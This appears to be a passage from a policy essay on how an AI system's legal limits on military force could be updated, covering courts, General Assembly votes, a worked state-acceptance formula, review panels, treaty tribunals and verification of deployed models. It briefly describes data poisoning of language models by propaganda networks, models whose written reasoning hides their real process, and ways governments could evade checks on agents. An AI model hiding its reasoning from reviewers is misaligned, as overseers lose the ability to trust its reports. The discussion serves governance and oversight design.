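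An AI system's refusal also calls for less caution than a criminal conviction. The Rome Statute requires judges to read the definition of a crime strictly, because a mistake could send an innocent person to prison. A refusal punishes nobody, so the government has a weaker claim to the benefit of the doubt than a defendant does.

*First Do No Harm* argues that the manifest threshold should exclude genuine humanitarian intervention even when the Security Council has not approved it. Someone would then have to judge which interventions are genuine. D'Alessandra notes that Russia justified its 2022 invasion of Ukraine partly with a baseless claim that Ukraine was committing genocide.

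A short list of forbidden acts might work better. One 2008 proposal would have added wars of aggression, and acts that aim at or result in the occupation or annexation of another state's territory, as examples in the threshold clause. States did not adopt these examples, but the final definition separately lists annexation by force, and military occupation resulting from an invasion or attack, as acts of aggression. A designer could use these as a minimum list. The system would refuse to help annex territory whatever the legal argument, and would need another rule for acts not on the list.

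### Waiting for an outside act

A designer can also choose to update the reference law only when a named outside body acts. The trigger is then a dated public document, which a machine can recognise and the deploying state cannot easily forge. But whichever body the designer chooses gains a great deal of power. In *A Quiet Revolution in the Making*, Zarbiyev (2023) quotes Bishop Hoadly's remark that whoever has absolute authority to interpret the laws is the true lawgiver. Zarbiyev adds that no formal instrument settles how much weight each interpreter of a treaty deserves.

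Treaty bodies, the expert committees that monitor how states carry out a treaty, are a weak basis for updating an AI system's limits because governments dispute their power to bind states. In 2008 the UN Human Rights Committee drafted a statement that its views in individual cases were legally binding. Several governments objected, the United States called the draft an "extraordinary assertion of authority", and the Committee dropped the claim. Ten years later the Committee wrote that a state whose aggression kills people violates the right to life. A system that updated on treaty bodies' decisions would have to treat that statement as authoritative despite the governments' objections.

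The International Court of Justice has a better claim to decide when the law has changed, because its judges hear both sides and publish reasons, and no single state controls the bench. But the judges cannot choose their cases. Fewer than half of UN members have accepted the Court's jurisdiction in general terms, and the United States gave notice in 1985 that it was withdrawing its acceptance, while Nicaragua's case was still pending. A deploying state could keep the legality of preventive strikes away from the Court for decades, and meanwhile the reference law would be fixed in practice. Even when a question reaches the Court, the judges may leave it open, as they did in 2005 on self-defence against large-scale attacks by irregular forces.

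The General Assembly can avoid part of this problem by voting to ask the Court for an advisory opinion, which does not require the consent of the state concerned. Such opinions are not binding, but that matters less here than in a lawsuit because the designer needs a reliable statement of the law rather than an order against anyone.

The Assembly, where no state has a veto, can also act quickly by itself. On 2 March 2022, six days after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, it voted 141 to 5, with 35 abstentions, to deplore the aggression. However, most resolutions of this kind only condemn one war, and governments vote with their alliances and trade in mind. A designer should admit only the rare resolutions that set out a general rule.

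The Security Council is a poor source of general rules because any permanent member can block it. D'Alessandra describes it as paralysed on protecting civilians. Some governments also worry about giving it more influence. In the 2008 talks on aggression, several pointed out that the General Assembly's 1974 definition lets the Council add to the list of aggressive acts. They feared that citing the whole resolution would let the Council extend the crime of aggression.

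Expert manuals are the easiest to apply. The Virginia-Georgetown manual, for example, has seven rules on attacks by armed groups and one on humanitarian intervention. But the project took six years, partly because of the pandemic. Graham recounts that the drafters revised the text after government representatives commented on it in May 2023, though those governments did not endorse it. Yoram Dinstein, one of the two lawyers who started the project, withdrew that August, leaving a drafting committee of five to agree on the final version. If a system adopted each new edition automatically, a few people whom no state had appointed could change what a government's AI would help it do.

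| | International Court of Justice | General Assembly | Expert manual |
|---|---|---|---|
| What starts an update | A case between consenting states, or a request for an opinion | A proposal and a vote | The drafters' decision to write or revise |
| Usual speed | Years | Days for one conflict, years for a general rule | Years |
| Who takes part | Fifteen judges from different regions | All UN members | Whoever the organisers invite |
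| Precision | High, but tied to the facts of the case | Low on most disputed points | High |
| Likeliest failure | The question never arrives, or the judges leave it open | Votes follow alliances | Experts write the law they would prefer |

The Assembly offers the best evidence of what states accept, and the Court is the best guide to what an accepted text means. A manual can help turn their conclusions into instructions for a machine, but should not trigger an update by itself. According to the manual's introduction, writers on this subject often let their views of what the law should be shape their account of what it is.

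### Counting acceptance over time

A designer who does not want to wait for an institution can have the system count states' reactions. The system's limits then change when the count reaches a set total, and whoever classifies the statements has most of the power over the result. The count should leave out the state making the claim and any allies fighting beside it, so that they cannot help authorize their own use of force. It can include the state they attack. That state is not neutral either, but one objection makes little difference among nearly 200 states, and the International Law Commission looks for reactions from the states affected.

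Objections deserve more weight than acceptances because a customary rule needs broad acceptance with little or no opposition. Objecting to a powerful state can also be risky, so governments that object probably mean it.

A waiting period would require the total to stay high for several years. This would filter out legal claims that a government improvises during a crisis, such as the American justifications for the Iran war, which changed twice in two months. International law has used delays before. States adopted the ICC's definition of aggression in 2010, but the Court could not apply it until July 2018, and according to the Nuremberg Academy, states had to review it seven years after that. A waiting period would also delay genuine changes in the law, and a government could still get around it by publishing its doctrine long before it planned to use it.

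The following formula combines these ideas. It is an illustration and does not come from any court or scholar. For each year *t*, the system calculates a score:

$$Q_t = \frac{A_t + sS_t - wO_t}{N-c}$$

Here *N* is the number of UN members (193) and *c* is the number of states excluded as claimants. Among the rest, *A* states expressly accept the claim, *O* object and *S* are silent. Each objection has weight *w*, and *s* is the share of silent states that the system counts as accepting. When *s* is zero, the score is acceptances minus weighted objections, divided by the number of states counted. The system admits the claim once the score has been at or above a threshold, *θ*, for *y* years in a row.

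In this example, the system excludes the deploying state and two allies, leaving 190 states. Each objection counts double, and the waiting period is ten years. The counts in the table are invented but loosely follow the known debates, in which states have accepted strikes on armed groups more readily than preventive strikes or humanitarian intervention. For the latter two, the table also shows the result if a statement by a bloc, such as the Non-Aligned Movement or the Group of 77, counts as an objection by every member.

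| Claim | Accept | Object | Silent | Score, *s* = 0 | Score, *s* = 0.5 | Score, *s* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Striking an armed group abroad | 70 | 15 | 105 | 21% | 49% | 76% |
| Preventive strike, bloc statements ignored | 5 | 30 | 155 | −29% | 12% | 53% |
| Preventive strike, bloc statements counted | 5 | 120 | 65 | −124% | −107% | −89% |
| Humanitarian intervention, bloc statements ignored | 5 | 20 | 165 | −18% | 25% | 68% |
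| Humanitarian intervention, bloc statements counted | 5 | 130 | 55 | −134% | −120% | −105% |

For armed groups, the first score is 70 minus twice 15, divided by 190, or 21%. If the numbers held for ten years and silence counted for nothing, a 20% threshold would admit only that claim, and a 50% threshold would admit none of the three. But if silence counted as full acceptance and the system ignored bloc statements, the 50% threshold would admit all three, including preventive strikes, which only five states had accepted and 30 had rejected.

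Bloc statements should normally count for each member that has not distanced itself from them. Small states often speak through a bloc because they have few lawyers, and ignoring the bloc would make them look silent. Silence is also poor evidence of agreement. Zarbiyev found that most governments barely reacted when the International Law Commission downgraded the legal weight of states' joint interpretations of treaties. Some lacked the capacity to respond, and others kept quiet for opportunistic reasons.

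The result for armed groups is also fragile. If one state switched from accepting the claim to objecting to it, the score would fall to 19.5% and a ten-year clock would restart. Counting each objection three times instead of twice would reduce the score to 13%. These settings have no correct values in law, so a designer who chooses them is making a legal judgment, even though the choice looks like arithmetic.

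The deploying state could also put pressure on objectors. If it persuaded ten of the 15 to stay silent on armed groups, perhaps by threatening their aid or trade, the score would rise from 21% to 32% with silence counted as zero, and from 76% to 92% with silence counted as acceptance. The system could resist this by keeping each objection on record until the state that made it expressly withdrew it. A small country might still give in, but it would have to withdraw its objection publicly.

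Strict settings have a drawback of their own, because they let inaction block legal change. With silence counted as zero and a threshold of 50%, a claim would need 95 express acceptances even if nobody objected. The Rome Statute has an even stricter rule for some amendments, which bind all its members only after seven-eighths have ratified. In 2008 some governments warned that just over one-eighth of members could hold up the aggression amendments indefinitely by failing to ratify. Under such a rule, a moving reference may hardly change.

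For new permissions, the strict settings are still better. Under them, the system would probably refuse some strikes on armed groups even though some lawyers already consider those strikes lawful, but the settings come closer to the broad acceptance that customary law requires. They would also need a check on where support comes from, since 70 acceptances could be mostly from one alliance. One solution is to require a proposed permission to pass the threshold separately in each of the UN's five regional groups.

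Statements need careful reading under every setting. China Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, reported that India reacted to the 2026 strikes on Iran by urging respect for sovereignty and a return to dialogue, without an explicit legal finding. The system should record India as silent on the legal claim. It should do the same for Western governments whose reactions were mild or supportive. Shany and Cohen take those reactions as a sign of general dissatisfaction with the law, according to their critics in Just Security.

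Propagandists could also try to manipulate an automated count. *Treaty-Following AI* cites studies of the pro-Russian Pravda network, which published as many as 10,000 articles a day, probably to influence language models. Later tests found that leading chatbots repeated false narratives at least 33% of the time. That campaign concerned politics, but someone could use the same method to invent legal support. The system should therefore count only documents that it can trace to the governments concerned.

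### Admitting prohibitions before permissions

A designer could admit new prohibitions with a lower threshold and a shorter wait than new permissions, since a state seldom breaks the law by refraining from force. Suppose 80 states agree that using a cyber operation to crash another country's stock exchange is an unlawful use of force, 20 object and 90 are silent. If objections count double and silence counts as zero, the score is 21%. The change would pass a rule for prohibitions with a 20% threshold and a one-year wait, but not a rule for permissions with a 50% threshold and a ten-year wait.

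A single legal change can both restrict and permit force. If states agreed that a certain kind of cyber operation is an armed attack, they would forbid more cyber operations but also give victims a right to respond with force. A system that accepts only changes that restrict force would have to use the new reading to refuse to carry out such an operation, but keep the old reading when its government wanted to bomb the hackers behind one. Lawyers would dislike using two definitions of the same term, but doing so can still be a sensible precaution if the designer presents it as one and not as a statement of the law.

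This design can also become too strict. Rival states could support a ban on methods that only the deploying state uses, since the ban would not restrict them. Excluding claimants from the count would not stop a large group of them. A government that expected its system to accumulate restrictions might never install it, or might replace it in the first serious crisis. A modest threshold for admitting new prohibitions is therefore safer than none.

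### Sending disputed cases to people

When the system itself finds that the law is unclear, it can instead pass the case to named people, who decide whether to accept the claim. They need to be named in advance, because an instruction to "ask the government" would return the question to the officials who want the strike. Candidates include judges, legislators from more than one party, and military lawyers outside the operation's chain of command. *Law-Following AI* suggests selecting judges at random, which would make it harder to pressure them beforehand.

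All these people would still come from the deploying state and might share its view of the threat. Asking them a narrow question would help, such as whether other states have accepted that a country may destroy a nuclear site before an attack is imminent. They could answer no and still think the strike wise.

A panel that needs a week to rule cannot help a country under attack, and one that has only ten minutes will probably approve whatever it receives. The designer therefore has to decide what happens if the panel does not answer in time, and in emergencies this default will often settle the case. For a claim of preventive self-defence, the default should be refusal, because a threat that is not yet imminent leaves time for people to decide. The panel could also rule on hypothetical cases in advance. *Treaty-Following AI* proposes this for treaty tribunals and calls it "jurisprudential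 red teaming".

The panel would also depend on the system for its description of the dispute. *Treaty-Following AI* warns that a model's written reasoning may not match the process that produced its answer, and that penalising bad reasoning in training can teach a model to hide it. *Mind The Gap* (2026) lists as a technical gap the assumption that an AI system can reflect on legal issues and decide to refuse. Panel members should therefore see the original documents, and should regularly review a random sample of cases that the system did not flag as disputed, to find disputes it missed.

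### Treaties with their own interpreters

States could avoid some of these problems by writing a treaty for their AI agents that specifies who will interpret it. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets parties give a term a special meaning, so they could define "imminent" for their agents in much more detail than the Charter does. *Treaty-Following AI* also proposes a tribunal or arbitral body whose decisions the agents would follow. The agents' legal reference would change when the tribunal ruled or the parties made a further agreement.

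Precedents include the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, which interprets the UN's main treaty on the oceans, and the International Whaling Commission, which can amend some provisions of its own treaty. A tribunal that both rivals had accepted would have more authority over a dispute between them than either side's lawyers. It would also tie the agents' interpretations of the law to human judgment.

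A tribunal can lose its parties' support if its rulings move too far from what they agreed. *Treaty-Following AI* cites the World Trade Organization as a warning. Its panels and Appellate Body came to play a large role in interpreting the treaty, although the treaty formally reserved interpretation to representatives of the member states. The United States later blocked the appointment of new Appellate Body members, and since December 2019 the body has had too few to hear appeals. If agents relied on a tribunal in that position, their legal reference would again become fixed, by accident, at the date of the last ruling.

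The treaty would also have to settle who prevails if the parties jointly reject the tribunal's interpretation. Lawyers traditionally assumed that the parties would, but Zarbiyev (2024), in *Are Joint Interpretive Agreements Conclusive*, shows that this has become less certain. In 2011 the International Law Commission wrote that an interpretation agreed by the parties prevails, but in 2018 it concluded that such agreements "are not necessarily legally binding". Arbitral tribunals in investment disputes have also questioned their effect. Without a clear clause, two AI agents could follow different authorities under the same treaty.

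Such a treaty can add restraints much more easily than it can remove them. Two states could agree that their agents will never help attack each other's nuclear sites, but they could not make it lawful for their agents to attack a third country's site, because the UN Charter prevails over conflicting treaties and the third country never consented. Adding a new tribunal to the Charter would be even harder, and *Treaty-Following AI* predicts that a treaty's existing interpreters will resist losing power to a new one.

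### Who controls the system

Every admission rule works only if the deploying state leaves it in place. A government that holds the model's weights can retrain the model, replace it, or give the work to another system. It can also reject the body that the rule relies on. D'Alessandra notes that the United States has withdrawn from the International Law Commission. The Commission's members sit as individuals and its texts remain available, but a government that has left could order its engineers to delete those texts from the reference law. The designer should specify in advance that a body keeps its role in updates even if the state leaves it.

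Other states could try to verify that a system remains unchanged. *Treaty-Following AI* suggests checking that nobody has altered the approved weights, and connecting agents to a certified server that compares random samples of their legal judgments with those of an independent agent. A government might evade these checks by using a hidden data centre or a private company's agents. It could also divide a forbidden operation among several agents, each of which might find its own part lawful. Other states would also have to repeat the checks for each new model. Few armed forces would let a rival inspect the systems that plan their wars, so verification seems more realistic for a narrow treaty than for the whole law on the use of force.

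A state can also restrain itself, for example by requiring a court and a legislative committee, as well as the defence ministry, to approve any change to the reference law. Ministers could still use a different system for the strike on the nuclear site, but they would have to do so deliberately, and there would be a record of the refusal they had bypassed.

The same lock has to cover the admission rule itself. If officials can lower the threshold from 50% to 20%, or start counting silence as acceptance, they can get a new permission admitted without persuading any other state. A change that loosens the rule should therefore wait at least as long as a new permission would, so that a government cannot make it in time for a strike it is already planning.
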